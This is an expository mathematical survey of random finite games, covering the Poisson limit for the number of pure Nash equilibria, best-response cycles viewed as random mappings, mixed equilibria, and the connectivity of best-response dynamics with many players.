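In their first example, a problem they credit to Yosef Rinott, they direct each edge of an n-dimensional cube by a fair coin toss and count the corners at which every edge points inward. The directed cube is the best-response graph of a random game with n players and two strategies each, and these corners are its pure equilibria. They obtain n/2ⁿ for b₁ because they leave each corner out of its own neighbourhood, but their theorem requires including it, which gives (n + 1)/2ⁿ. Their final bound still holds for two or more players because they round the factor 0.63 up to 1.

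They also count the corners at which exactly r edges point outward. In a game, these are the profiles that exactly r players want to leave. There are C(n, r) of them on average, and for fixed r their number is again approximately Poisson when n is large. A random ten-player game with two strategies per player has, on average, one pure equilibrium and ten profiles that only one player wants to leave.

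The same approach describes where the equilibria are as well as how many there are. Suppose we ignore the game and mark each profile independently with probability 1/kⁿ. In a large random game, the set of equilibria has nearly the same distribution as this set of marked profiles. For ten players with two strategies each, another theorem by Arratia and colleagues implies that no statistical test can reliably tell the two apart. For any test, the probability of mistaking equilibria for independent marks and the probability of the opposite mistake add up to at least 0.97, compared with 1 for guessing without looking at the data.

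The Chen–Stein method is easier to use than inclusion–exclusion or factorial moments, and it automatically gives an error bound. It can also work when higher moments are badly behaved. In a problem about matches between DNA sequences, for example, Arratia and colleagues use it to prove a Poisson limit even though the third moment of the count can grow without bound. This last advantage isn't needed for random games, because the factorial moments of the number of pure equilibria are all at most 1.

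### Why local dependence is enough

In the baseline model, a short proof gives an even better bound. It uses a sequence of numbers that starts with f(1) = 1 − 1/e and continues with

f(x + 1) = x·f(x) − 1/e.

The first few values are about 0.632, 0.264, 0.161 and 0.114, and the sequence continues to fall towards zero. The quantity f(N + 1) − N·f(N), where the second term is zero when N is zero, equals 1 − 1/e if the game has no equilibrium and −1/e otherwise. Its expected value is therefore P(N = 0) − 1/e, the gap we want to bound.

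To find that expected value another way, pick any profile s and let V be the number of equilibria outside its neighbourhood. If s is an equilibrium, none of its neighbours is, so N = V + 1. Whether s is an equilibrium is independent of V. Each of the kⁿ profiles therefore contributes E[f(V + 1)]/kⁿ to the expected value of N·f(N). The contributions are equal because every profile has the same kind of neighbourhood, and they add up to E[f(V + 1)]. Hence

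P(N = 0) − 1/e = E[f(N + 1) − f(V + 1)].

The numbers N and V differ only by the equilibria in the neighbourhood of s. This neighbourhood contains 1 + n(k − 1) profiles, each an equilibrium with probability 1/kⁿ, so the expected difference is δ. If δ is small, N and V are usually equal and the right-hand side is close to zero.

The sequence f also determines the direction of the error. N is never smaller than V, and f falls as its argument increases, so the right-hand side is negative. Each extra equilibrium lowers f by at most f(1) − f(2), which is exactly 1/e. Therefore

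(1 − δ)/e ≤ P(N = 0) < 1/e.

The probability of having no pure equilibrium is thus below 1/e at every finite size, so more than 63.2% of generic games have a pure equilibrium. The constant in the error bound also falls from 0.63 to about 0.37, which lowers the bound for ten-by-ten games from 0.12 to 0.070.

### More players or more strategies

The actual gap is smaller still. For small δ, the jth factorial moment is approximately 1 − δ·j(j − 1)/2. Substituting this into the alternating sum gives

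P(N = 0) ≈ 1/e − δ/(2e).

The remaining error is of order δ². For ten players with two strategies each, the approximate gap is 0.00198 and the actual gap is 0.00199. The speed of convergence therefore depends on how quickly δ shrinks.

With two players, δ is (2k − 1)/k², or roughly 2/k, so the gap is about 1/(ek). Doubling the number of strategies only halves the gap because the number of profiles grows like k² while the number of neighbours grows like 2k, so the neighbours' share falls in proportion to 1/k. With three players the share falls like 3/k², and with n players like n/kⁿ⁻¹.

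Adding a player has a much stronger effect. It multiplies the number of profiles by k but gives each profile only k − 1 more neighbours. If each player has two strategies, δ is (n + 1)/2ⁿ, which roughly halves with each additional player. With twenty players, the Chen–Stein bound on the error is about 0.00001.

The number of profiles is therefore a poor guide to how close a game is to the limit. Two players with 32 strategies each have 1,024 profiles, the same number as ten players with two strategies each. But each profile in the two-player game has 62 neighbours instead of ten, and δ is nearly six times as large. Two players would need about 186 strategies each, or nearly 35,000 profiles, to match the δ of the ten-player game.

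### Who proved the Poisson limit

Goldberg, Goldman and Newman, and later Dresher, had found only the limiting probability that an equilibrium exists. Powers established the full distribution in 1990, for games in which at least two players' numbers of strategies grow. The proof uses Chen's theorem, with a version of b₁ for players who may have different numbers of strategies. If player i has kᵢ strategies, it is

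δ = (1 + Σ(kᵢ − 1))/(k₁k₂…kₙ), summed over all n players.

If only one player's number of strategies grows, δ approaches 1/M, where M is the number of strategy combinations available to the other players. The error bound therefore does not go to zero, which is consistent with the limit being binomial rather than Poisson. Powers stated the Poisson theorem for growing numbers of strategies, but δ also goes to zero when the number of players grows.

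According to Amiet and colleagues, Stanford also derived Powers's theorem, the limit for growing numbers of strategies, as a corollary of the exact formula of 1995. Scarsini and Rinott, in *On the number of pure strategy Nash equilibria in random games* (2000), proved the Poisson limit as the number of players grows, with any fixed number of strategies. Their framework covers growing numbers of both players and strategies, and allows the players' payoffs at the same profile to be correlated.

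Later authors credit different sources for the limit with many players. Quattropani and Scarsini attribute it to the 2000 paper, while Pradelski and Tarbush (2025), in *On the existence of pure epsilon-equilibria*, call it a classic result due to Arratia, Goldstein and Gordon. The 1989 cube example covers the case of two strategies per player, but Arratia and colleagues present it as a problem about random graphs.

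Pradelski and Tarbush derive the limit from a general theorem about properties of individual profiles, such as being an equilibrium. The theorem applies if all profiles are equally likely to have the property and any dependence between profiles is weak and confined to nearby ones. If the expected number of profiles with the property tends to a constant, the number of such profiles is approximately Poisson. For pure equilibria in the baseline model, Pradelski and Tarbush's version of the Chen–Stein bound is δ.

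They also show that convergence is uniform when players have different numbers of strategies, provided no player has more than some fixed maximum. In the baseline model, convergence is uniform even without a maximum. Giving any player more strategies lowers δ, so for a given number of players, δ is largest when everyone has two. With ten or more players, P(N = 0) is therefore between 0.3639 and 0.3679, however many strategies each has.

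## Cycle counts in two-player random games

Best-response cycles are easiest to count in two-player games, where they appear as loops in the strategy graph. In the baseline model, each strategy's arrow is equally likely to point to any of the opponent's k strategies, independently of the other arrows. Whether a pure equilibrium exists then depends on the number and lengths of these loops.

### Random mappings

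A random mapping sends each element of a finite set to a randomly chosen element of that set. According to *Limit distributions for cycles of random parking functions* (2025), Bernard Harris began the study of their cycles. Computer scientists use random mappings to analyse random number generators and methods for factoring whole numbers (*Cycle structure of random parking functions*, 2022). The strategy graph is a two-sided random mapping, in which every arrow goes from a strategy of one player to a strategy of the other. Jerzy Jaworski studied this version in 1985, and Karelas and colleagues prove its main properties again for games.

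Every strategy has an outgoing arrow, so every strategy graph has at least one loop. Strategies not on a loop form trees whose arrows lead into the loops. A pure equilibrium is a loop of order 1, which contains one strategy of each player, so a game has no pure equilibrium exactly when all its loops have order 2 or more.

### How many loops of each order

To describe a possible loop of order l, list l of Row's strategies and l of Column's in the order in which the loop visits them. There are k(k − 1)…(k − l + 1) ways to make each list. This counts every loop l times, because any of its l Row strategies can come first. A particular loop requires 2l arrows to lead to the right strategies, which happens with probability 1/k²ˡ. The expected number of loops of order l is therefore

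μₗ = (1/l) × [(1 − 1/k)(1 − 2/k)…(1 − (l − 1)/k)]².

For l = 1, this gives the known average of one pure equilibrium. When each player has two strategies and l = 2, it gives 1/8, the share of random two-by-two games with a matching-pennies cycle.

When i is small compared with k, 1 − i/k is close to e^(−i/k). Multiplying these factors gives

μₗ ≈ (1/l) e^(−l²/k),

which Karelas and colleagues prove for l much smaller than k^(2/3). For orders well below √k, the exponential is close to 1 and the average is about 1/l. Beyond √k, it falls rapidly.

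| Order | Average number, k = 10 | Average number, k = 100 | Limit of the average | Limiting chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equilibrium) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 63% |
| 2 | 0.405 | 0.490 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 3 | 0.173 | 0.314 | 0.333 | 28% |
| 5 | 0.018 | 0.163 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 10 | below 0.001 | 0.039 | 0.1 | 10% |

The last column follows from a Poisson limit, which Karelas and colleagues prove with factorial moments. Two different loops cannot share a strategy, so j loops of order l use jl strategies of each player. The jth factorial moment of the number of loops is

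(1/lʲ) × [(1 − 1/k)(1 − 2/k)…(1 − (jl − 1)/k)]².

As k grows, this tends to 1/lʲ, the jth factorial moment of a Poisson variable with mean 1/l. The chance of at least one loop of order l therefore tends to 1 − e^(−1/l).

Longer cycles are rarer, but play can enter them through more strategies. These effects cancel for orders well below √k, and Heinrich and colleagues find that play from a random start is about equally likely to end in a cycle of each such order.

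If Row has m strategies and Column has K, the average number of best-response cycles that use l strategies of each player is about (1/l) e^(−l²(1/m + 1/K)/2). When K is much larger than m, 1/K is negligible compared with 1/m, so the smaller number of strategies limits the length of the cycles.

### The longest cycle

The length of the longest cycle is typically of order √k. Karelas and colleagues prove the upper bound with the first moment method and the lower bound with the second moment method.

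In large games, the expected numbers of cycles of all orders above 2√k sum to about 0.002. The probability that such a cycle exists cannot exceed this sum, so at most about 0.2% of large games have one.

For the lower bound, let Z be the number of cycles of order between c√k and √k, where c is a small constant. Each order l in this range contributes at least about 1/(el) to the mean of Z, so the mean is at least about log(1/c)/e, where log is the natural logarithm. Two cycles with no strategy in common depend on different arrows and so are independent. Two different cycles that share a strategy cannot both occur. It follows that E[Z(Z − 1)] is at most the square of the mean, which makes the variance of Z at most its mean. Chebyshev's inequality then gives

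P(Z = 0) ≤ 1/E[Z], which is at most about e/log(1/c).

Choosing a small enough c makes this bound as small as we like. The proof shows how fast the longest cycle grows, but it is of little use for estimating that cycle's length. To bring the bound below 10%, c must be about 10⁻¹², so c√k is less than 1 for any game of realistic size.

Considering all the strategies on loops together gives a better estimate. Let M be the number of Row's strategies on loops, which is also the number of Column's. Following two arrows from one of these Row strategies leads to another, or back to the same one if it belongs to an equilibrium. Following two arrows therefore permutes Row's M strategies, and by symmetry every permutation is equally likely. A loop of order l is a cycle of length l in this permutation.

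In a random permutation of M elements, the expected number of cycles of length l is 1/l if l is at most M, and zero otherwise. The average number of loops of order l is therefore P(M ≥ l)/l. Comparing this with the formula for μₗ gives

P(M ≥ l) = [(1 − 1/k)(1 − 2/k)…(1 − (l − 1)/k)]² ≈ e^(−l²/k).

The average of M is about 0.886√k. With 10,000 strategies per player, only about 89 of each player's strategies are on loops.

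The longest loop contains the same share of these strategies as it does of the points on loops in an ordinary random mapping. *A note on the Screaming Toes game* (Tavaré, 2020) gives the distribution of the number of points on loops in an ordinary random mapping of n points, which has a mean of about 1.253√n. *Components and Cycles of Random Mappings* (Finch, 2022) gives the longest loop an average of about 0.782√n points, which is 62% of that mean. Taking 62% of 0.886√k gives an average order of about 0.55√k for the longest loop in a game.

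With 10,000 strategies per player, the longest loop has an order of about 55 on average and passes through about 110 of the game's 100 million profiles. The permutation gives a much better lower bound than Chebyshev's inequality, with only about a 3.5% chance in large games that the longest loop has order below √k/10.

### The total number of loops

Although the length of the longest cycles grows like √k, the number of loops grows only logarithmically. Karelas and colleagues prove that the average number of loops is about (log k)/2. The averages μₗ are close to 1/l for orders l up to around √k and negligible well beyond that, so their sum is about log √k = (log k)/2. More precisely, the average number of loops approaches (log k)/2 + 0.29.

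| Strategies per player | Average number of loops | Average number of best-response cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.66 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 2.66 | 1.66 |
| 10,000 | 4.90 | 3.90 |
| 1,000,000 | 7.20 | 6.20 |

Diaconescu-Grabari and Panario (2026), in *Analytic Combinatorics of d-Set Mappings and Their Applications*, show that how the strategies are divided between the two players affects only the constant term, not the coefficient of one half, as long as each player's share stays fixed as the total grows.

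A component consists of a loop and all the strategies that lead into it. Jennie Hansen and Jaworski found the limiting distribution of component sizes in *Large components of bipartite random mappings*. Their result holds regardless of how fast one player's number of strategies grows relative to the other's. In the limit, two strategies picked at random belong to the same component with probability 2/3. A large game may have several loops, but most of the strategies usually lead into a few of them.

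### How often every loop is long

A game without a pure equilibrium rarely has only long cycles. To find out how rarely, we need the probability that cycles of all the short orders are absent at once. Karelas and colleagues prove the Poisson limit for one order at a time, but the same calculation works for several. Cycles that share no strategies depend on separate arrows, and the strategies used by some cycles have almost no effect on the number of ways to choose the others. The joint factorial moments therefore tend to the products of the separate ones, and the numbers of cycles of different orders become independent in the limit. Tavaré gives the same joint limit for ordinary random mappings.

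A party game from a book by Peter Cameron illustrates this independence. People stand in a circle, and each looks at someone else's feet. At a signal, everyone looks up at that person's eyes, and any two people who make eye contact scream. Because nobody looks at their own feet, a scream corresponds to a loop of length 2 in a random mapping without loops of length 1. Tavaré shows that the chance of a scream tends to 1 − e^(−1/2), about 39%. A loop of length 2 has the same limiting chance when people may look at their own feet, so forbidding loops of length 1 does not make loops of length 2 more common in large groups. It does in small groups, and with ten people the chance of a scream is 47%.

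The chance that a large game has no loop of order L or less therefore tends to

e⁻¹ × e^(−1/2) × … × e^(−1/L) = exp(−(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/L)).

| L | Limiting chance that every loop has order above L |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.006 |

The first row gives the chance that a game has no pure equilibrium. For large L, the chance that a game has no cycle of order L or less is about 0.56/L, so the share of games in which every cycle has an order comparable to √k tends to zero as k grows. Among large games without a pure equilibrium, 39% have a cycle of order 2, the same share as among games with a pure equilibrium. Only about 15% of large games without a pure equilibrium have no cycle of order 10 or less.

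Nearly every large game has a cycle of some order, whether or not it has a pure equilibrium. A game has no cycles only if the permutation of its M loop strategies leaves every strategy in place, which happens with probability 1/M!. Averaging this probability over M gives the exact share of games without cycles, which is about 5.4/k when k is large.

| Strategies per player | No cycle | A cycle and a pure equilibrium | A cycle and no pure equilibrium |
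|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38.7% | 28.4% | 32.8% |
| 30 | 16.0% | 48.5% | 35.5% |
| 100 | 5.2% | 58.4% | 36.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 62.7% | 36.8% |

The row for 30 strategies agrees with Pangallo and colleagues' finding that nearly half of such games have both a cycle and a pure equilibrium. In small games, the absence of a pure equilibrium helps predict whether there is a cycle, because many games with an equilibrium have no cycle. But with 1,000 strategies each, more than 99% of games with a pure equilibrium also have a cycle.

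Most games have a long cycle, whether or not they have a pure equilibrium. In the limit, fewer than 4% of games have a longest loop of order below √k/10 or above 2√k. Even if all these exceptions had a pure equilibrium, they would make up less than 6% of the games that have one. If none of them did, they would make up about 10% of the games without one. A game without a pure equilibrium must have a cycle, though not necessarily a long one, and a game with a long cycle can still have a pure equilibrium.

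### Cycles under other payoff structures

Independent payoffs are only one possibility. Karelas and colleagues also study four kinds of games in which Row's payoff matrix is random and determines Column's:

- In a zero-sum game, Column's payoff is the negative of Row's at every profile.
- In a common-interest game, both players receive the same payoff.
- In a symmetric game, Column's payoff at profile (i, j) equals Row's at (j, i), so the players have interchangeable roles.
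- In an antisymmetric game, Column's payoff at (i, j) is the negative of Row's at (j, i).

| Payoffs | Average number of cycles of fixed order l ≥ 2, in the limit | Average number of loops, approximately | Order of the longest cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1/l | (log k)/2 | comparable to √k |
| Antisymmetric | 1/l | (log k)/2 | comparable to √k |
| Zero-sum | 1/l | (log k)/2 | comparable to √k |
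| Symmetric | 1/l if l is even, 2/l if l is odd | 3(log k)/4 | comparable to √k |
| Common-interest | 0 | k/2, all equilibria | no cycles |

Zero-sum games are the clearest test of whether long cycles explain missing equilibria. With ten strategies per player, only about one zero-sum game in 9,200 has a pure equilibrium, and the share falls rapidly as the number of strategies k grows. Yet cycles of every fixed order of 2 or more become as common as in independent games, and the longest cycle still has an order comparable to √k. Moving from independent to zero-sum games therefore lowers the share of large games with a pure equilibrium from 63% to almost zero without a corresponding change in the longer cycles.

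Equilibria are rare in zero-sum games because the same payoff must be the highest in its column, to suit Row, and the lowest in its row, to suit Column. A longer cycle requires these extremes to be in different cells. Each row on the cycle must have its lowest payoff in one particular cell, while another cell in that row must have the highest payoff in its column. That column maximum is very unlikely to be the row's lowest payoff, so the lowest is almost certainly in one of the other k − 1 cells. The probability of meeting each condition is therefore about 1/(k − 1), instead of 1/k with independent payoffs. The difference is negligible in large games unless the cycle's order is comparable to k, but it matters in small games. A third of two-by-two zero-sum games have a matching-pennies cycle, compared with an eighth of those with independent payoffs.

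A symmetric game has more loops because its strategy graph comes from a single ordinary random mapping, which sends each strategy number to its best response for both players. Successive best responses alternate between Row's and Column's copies of these numbers. If a loop in the mapping has odd length l, one circuit ends on the opposite player's copy of the starting strategy, so it takes two circuits to close and gives one loop of order l in the strategy graph. If l is even, one circuit returns to the original copy, which gives two separate loops of order l/2, one starting from each player's copy.

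The ordinary mapping has about (log k)/2 cycles on average, and roughly half of them have odd length. The odd cycles give (log k)/4 cycles in the game, and the even ones give twice that, for a total of 3(log k)/4. Symmetric games have about two pure equilibria on average, more than independent games, even though they also have more cycles.

Common-interest games are potential games, with the shared payoff as the potential, so they have no cycles. Play always reaches a pure equilibrium, usually after very few moves. For a sequence of j arrows to form a path, each arrow must lead to a best response and the payoffs must rise along the path. If each player has k strategies, a given sequence meets these conditions with probability about 1/(kʲ j!), and there are about 2kʲ⁺¹ possible sequences. The expected number of paths of length j is therefore about 2k/j!, which falls below 1 once j! exceeds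 2k. The longest path typically has only nine or ten arrows when each player has a million strategies, and about log k/log log k arrows in general.

### Mixed equilibria with two strategies each

Nash's theorem guarantees a mixed equilibrium in games without a pure one, but it doesn't specify how many strategies each player must mix. In *Nash Equilibria in Random Games*, Bárány, Vempala and Vetta (2007) prove that a random two-player game has, with high probability, an equilibrium in which each player uses at most two strategies. The probability that no such equilibrium exists is at most a constant times 1/log k if the payoffs are drawn independently from a normal distribution, and at most a constant times 1/log² k if they are drawn independently from a uniform distribution on an interval.

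The proof represents Column's strategies as points in the plane. Given two of Row's strategies, the coordinates of each point are Column's payoffs against the first and the second. If Row mixes the two strategies, Column's expected payoff is a weighted average of the coordinates, so Column's best responses are the points farthest in the direction set by the weights. These points are on the boundary of the convex hull, the smallest convex shape containing all the points. If two of Column's strategies are the ends of a hull edge that faces up and to the right, both are best responses to the same mixture, so Column is willing to mix them.

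In a mixed equilibrium, Column's two strategies must form such an edge in the picture based on Row's pair, and Row's two must form one in the picture based on Column's pair. Let E be the expected number of such edges in one picture. A given pair of strategies forms one with probability E/C(k, 2). The players' payoffs are independent, so both conditions hold with probability [E/C(k, 2)]². There are C(k, 2)² ways to choose a pair for each player, so the expected number of these equilibria is E².

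The number of pure equilibria has mean 1 for games of every size, but E² grows without limit. E grows at least like log k for uniform payoffs and at least like √(log k) for normal ones. Bárány and colleagues also bound the second moment, because the mean could grow even if a few games had most of the equilibria. Two choices of strategy pairs are dependent only if they share a strategy, and such choices contribute little enough for Chebyshev's inequality to show that the probability of finding no equilibrium tends to zero.

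The limit is proven, but convergence may be slow. For normal payoffs, squaring the number of strategies only halves the bound, and the theorem does not give the bound's constant. Unlike results about pure equilibria, the theorem also depends on the payoff distribution, because mixing involves the sizes of payoffs as well as their ranking. Bárány and colleagues leave the question open for other distributions.

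The theorem also justifies a simple search that checks all the pure profiles first, then all the ways for each player to mix two strategies, then three, and so on. With high probability, the search ends by the second stage and takes at most a constant times k³ log log k steps. No comparably fast method is known for arbitrary two-player games. Bárány and colleagues cite experiments by Porter, Nudelman and Shoham in which this kind of search worked very well.

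These mixed equilibria need not come from best-response cycles of order 2, which only 39% of large games have. Each strategy in the mixture must be a best response to the opponent's mixture, but it need not be a best response to either of the opponent's two strategies alone. One alternative may do better against the first strategy and another against the second, while both do worse against the mixture.

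## Cycles and connectivity with three or more players

In a two-player game, best-response play can never leave a cycle once it enters one, but with three or more players it can leave some cycles. Adding players makes cycles far more numerous but also much easier to leave.

### Short cycles

In a game with n players and two strategies each, fixing the strategies of all but two players leaves a plane of four profiles, in which those two players face a random two-by-two game. With probability 1/8, the four profiles form a matching-pennies cycle. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of players and 2ⁿ⁻² ways to fix everyone else's strategies. A ten-player game therefore has 45 × 256 = 11,520 planes and, on average, 1,440 cycles of four profiles. Since the game has only 1,024 profiles, each profile lies on about 5.6 of these cycles on average.

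Games without any cycle are correspondingly rare. Johnston and colleagues prove that acyclic games make up at most a fraction exp(−cn2ⁿ) of the generic games with a pure equilibrium, where c is a positive constant. They divide the players into pairs, 1 with 2, 3 with 4 and so on, and consider only the planes of these pairs. No two of these planes share a line, so each contains a cycle independently of the others. Ten players with two strategies each have 5 × 256 = 1,280 such planes, and the probability that none contains a cycle is (7/8)¹²⁸⁰, which is below 10⁻⁷⁴.

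The bound also covers games with more strategies, because a plane of any size contains a cycle with probability at least 1/8. The probability is much higher for larger planes, about 61% when the two players have ten strategies each.

### Ways out of a short cycle

A cycle of four profiles in a ten-player game involves two players and leaves eight bystanders. If everyone has two strategies, each bystander wants to switch at each of the four profiles with probability 1/2, so the cycle has 16 exits on average. The probability that it has none is 1/2³². A game can have many such cycles, but only about one game in three million has one without an exit.

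| Players, with two strategies each | Average number of four-profile cycles | Average number without an exit | Share of games with no cycle of any length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 87.5% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.047 | 45.5% |
| 4 | 3 | 0.012 | 4.5% |
| 10 | 1,440 | 0.0000003 | less than 1 in 10⁷⁴ |

Every game with three players and two strategies each is weakly acyclic if it has a pure equilibrium, because play can always leave a best-response cycle and reach an equilibrium. The strategy profiles are the corners of a cube, and any corner that is not on a given cycle is next to one that is. If the corner off the cycle is a pure equilibrium, all its arrows point inward, so play can move to it directly from the cycle.

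In larger games, an exit may lead only to another cycle or back to the same one. With four or more players, a game can also have both a pure equilibrium and a four-profile cycle with no exit. Johnston and colleagues show that this happens with probability at least 1/k⁵ⁿ. Among games with an equilibrium, the share that are not weakly acyclic therefore cannot shrink faster than exponentially in n when the number of strategies is fixed. Proving that it does shrink requires following best responses through the whole graph.

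### Percolation on the cube

Amiet and colleagues do this for two strategies per player by relating best responses to percolation, a model in which each connection in a network is independently open or closed. With two strategies, the best-response graph is an n-dimensional cube whose edges point in independent random directions.

We choose a starting profile before drawing the game, then build up the set of profiles that best responses can reach from it. At each step, we look at an edge between a profile in the set and one outside it. If the arrow points outward, we add the outside profile to the set. If it points inward, we can ignore the edge from then on, because even if the outside profile joins the set later by another route, the edge will then connect two profiles already in the set. We therefore check each edge at most once, and only for whether play can cross it in the direction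 needed.

The resulting set has the same distribution as the set of corners that remain joined to the starting corner when each edge of the cube, now without arrows, is deleted with probability 1/2. Paul Erdős and Joel Spencer studied this random graph in 1979. With high probability, all its corners are in one connected piece, except for isolated corners that have lost all n of their edges. There are 2ⁿ corners, and each is isolated with probability 1/2ⁿ, so the average number of isolated corners is 1.

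An equilibrium is not among the exceptions, because the exceptions are isolated. All n neighbours of an equilibrium have arrows pointing to it, so if best responses could not reach the equilibrium, they could not reach any of its neighbours either, which would leave a cluster of n + 1 profiles out of reach. With high probability, the starting profile can therefore reach every pure equilibrium, unless it is itself an equilibrium.

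This result applies to a single starting profile, and a game has 2ⁿ of them. It also does not rule out play entering a trap, since a profile may be able to reach both an equilibrium and a trap. Amiet and colleagues prove that play converges, but they assume that payoffs sometimes tie. A further difficulty with three or more strategies is that the arrows on a line are no longer independent, because they all point to the same winner.

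### Many players

In a connected game, every profile that is not an equilibrium can reach every equilibrium, so there are no traps. Johnston and colleagues prove that most generic games with a pure equilibrium are connected when there are many more players than strategies. For suitable positive constants c and δ, the connected fraction of these games is at least 1 − e^(−cn) if k is at most δ√(n/log n). About 63% of large generic games have a pure equilibrium, so about the same share of large generic games are connected, as Johnston and colleagues pointed out in the 2023 version of the paper.

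The proof starts from profiles with many arrows in both directions. Call a profile well connected if it wins at least n/(3k) and at most 3n/4 of its n lines. A profile wins n/k lines on average, and the probability that a given profile is not well connected is at most e^(−n/(10k)). Take any profile and choose one other profile on each of its lines. These n neighbours share no lines, so whether one is well connected is independent of the others. The probability that none of them is well connected is therefore at most e^(−n²/(10k)), which is small enough that, with high probability, every profile has a well-connected neighbour.

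The next step is to join well-connected profiles that differ in at most three players' strategies. Suppose u and v differ in exactly three. Johnston and colleagues look for routes of 13 moves from u to v:

1. A player who wants to leave u switches strategy, and then a player on whose line v is the winner also switches.
2. Each of the three players who must change strategy does so with the help of another player, who moves away beforehand and moves back afterwards. This takes nine moves.
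3. The two players from the first step return to their original strategies, which brings play to v.

The detours make the routes longer but provide many alternatives. For any choice of the two players in the first step, such a route exists with probability at least 1/(16k). There are at least n²/(50k) choices, and different choices use different lines, so the probability that every choice fails is at most e^(−n²/(800k²)). This bound must remain small when multiplied by the number of pairs of profiles, which is about k²ⁿ, so the theorem requires k to be no larger than about √(n/log n).

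Well-connected profiles that are farther apart can reach each other in stages. We take any path between them on the grid of profiles, ignoring the arrows, and replace each intermediate profile with a well-connected neighbour. Consecutive profiles in the new sequence differ in at most three players' strategies, so best responses lead from each to the next, and all the well-connected profiles can therefore reach one another.

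The argument still has to cover the unusual profiles. With high probability, every profile that is not an equilibrium can reach more than n/2 profiles, at least one of which is well connected. An equilibrium wins all n of its lines, so many profiles lead to it, and at least one of them is well connected. Play can therefore get from any profile that is not an equilibrium to a well-connected one, from there to any other well-connected one, and then to any equilibrium.

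The theorem doesn't specify how many players are enough, and the estimates in its proof are very loose. When each player has two strategies, the bound on the 13-move routes only becomes useful above about 4,400 players. Simulations suggest that far fewer are enough. Johnston and colleagues drew ten thousand games with a pure equilibrium for each of several small sizes, and found that the share of connected games gets close to 1 even with relatively few players and strategies.

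Play can still reach an equilibrium in some games that are not connected. Suppose a profile's only outgoing arrow leads to an equilibrium. Play from that profile ends there and cannot reach any other equilibrium, so the game is not connected if it has a second equilibrium. With n players and two strategies each, a game has n/2ⁿ⁻¹ such profiles on average, or about 0.02 for ten players.

Best responses cannot necessarily reach every profile that has an incoming arrow. The exceptions include profiles that win exactly one line, on which no other profile wins any line at all. Only the k − 1 other profiles on that line can reach such a profile. The average number of these profiles is

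n × [(k − 1)ᵏ/kᵏ⁻¹]ⁿ⁻¹.

The fraction in brackets is 1/2 for two strategies, 8/9 for three and 81/64 for four. The average therefore grows exponentially with the number of players when there are four or more strategies. With two or three it tends to zero, but slowly for three, where it is still about 1 with 30 players. Johnston and colleagues prove that in games with two or three strategies, with high probability, every non-equilibrium profile can reach every profile with an incoming arrow.

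### Many strategies: long cycles as routes

If k is much larger than n, hardly any profiles have many incoming arrows. With three players and 100 strategies each, no player is playing a best response in 97% of profiles, so no arrows lead to those profiles. Johnston and colleagues needed a new proof for such games, which they published in January 2026 and which uses long cycles instead of well-connected profiles.

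If the strategies of everyone except players 1 and 2 are fixed, the remaining k² profiles form a slice. Within it, the two players face an ordinary two-player random game, whose longest cycle typically has length comparable to √k. There are kⁿ⁻² slices, and their games are independent because players 1 and 2 have different lines in each.

Johnston and colleagues call a cycle in a slice good if it passes through at least √k profiles and its basin contains at least k²/(800 log k) profiles. The basin is the set of profiles in the slice that lead into the cycle when only players 1 and 2 move.

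For large k, each slice contains a good cycle with probability at least 1/100. If players 1 and 2 take turns best-responding from some profile in the slice, each best response is a new random draw from the k strategies until one of the players repeats a strategy. As in the birthday problem, the first repeat comes after roughly √k draws. The repeated strategy is equally likely to be any of that player's earlier ones, apart from a small complication at the start, so the cycle often takes up a large part of the path. On average, at least a ninth of the slice's profiles lead into cycles of √k or more profiles. A slice has at most 2 log k cycles on average, so usually at least one long cycle has a large basin.

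These cycles would be traps if players 1 and 2 were alone. The moves of the other players join them together. Take three players and two good cycles in different slices, and start from the profiles on one of the cycles:

| Who moves | Approximate number of profiles reached |
|---|---|
| Nobody yet | √k, all on the starting cycle |
| Player 3 | √k, in about as many slices |
| Players 1 and 2, alternately | k |
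| Player 3 | k, in a constant fraction of all slices |
| Players 1 and 2, alternately | k√k |
| Player 3 | √k in the slice of the other cycle |

These numbers leave out constant factors. In the last step, player 3's best response leads to the right slice with probability 1/k, so k√k profiles give about √k arrivals there. Each arrival is in the other cycle's basin with probability at least about 1/(800 log k), so for large k at least one almost certainly is. The probability of failure is at most exp(−c√k/log k) for some constant c, which is small enough for the argument to cover all pairs of good cycles at once. With more players, play can move from slice to slice through a chain of good cycles.

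Long cycles help because each profile on a cycle gives player 3 another chance to leave. A cycle of four profiles gives only four chances, so player 3 is more likely to fail to leave.

Play must also be able to reach a good cycle. From any profile that is not an equilibrium, at least one player's best response leads to a different profile, and from there the other players' best responses lead to more. With high probability, every exploration that follows these best responses enters many slices that no earlier step has touched. In each of these slices, it has a chance of at least a constant divided by log k of landing in the basin of a good cycle. This applies to all profiles that are not equilibria, including those on short cycles, and the probability that any of them fails to reach a good cycle is at most k^(−cn) for some constant c.

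### Working backwards from an equilibrium

Play can reach the good cycles from almost anywhere, so the remaining question is whether it can get from a good cycle to a given equilibrium. Johnston and colleagues answer this by tracing best responses backwards.

An equilibrium is the best-response profile on each of its n lines, so the k − 1 other profiles on each line lead to it. Each of those profiles lies on n − 1 further lines and is the best-response profile on each with probability 1/k. When it is, all the other profiles on that line can reach the equilibrium too. One line therefore produces (n − 1)(k − 1)/k new lines on average, which is close to n − 1 when k is large.

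This is a branching process, the standard model of a family tree in which every individual has a random number of children. The lines are the individuals. The process starts with n of them, and the number of children is approximately Poisson with mean n − 1. Let η be the probability that the family of a single line eventually dies out. For this to happen, the families of all its children must die out, which gives

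η = e^((n − 1)(η − 1)).

The relevant η is the smallest positive solution. The whole process ends only if all n original lines die out, so its extinction probability is p = ηⁿ.

If the process dies out, only a few lines lead to the equilibrium, and most profiles cannot reach it. We call such an equilibrium isolated. If the process survives, it grows to about k^(2/3) lines. Further steps backwards give a similar number of player 3's lines, each of which crosses all k slices that differ only in player 3's strategy. A good cycle occupies at least √k of the k² profiles in its slice, so a given crossing point lies on one with probability roughly 1/k^(3/2). Multiplying the number of lines, the number of slices and this probability gives about k^(1/6) points where the lines meet good cycles. This number grows with k, and with high probability at least one such point exists. Every good cycle can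 then reach the equilibrium, because all the good cycles can reach one another.

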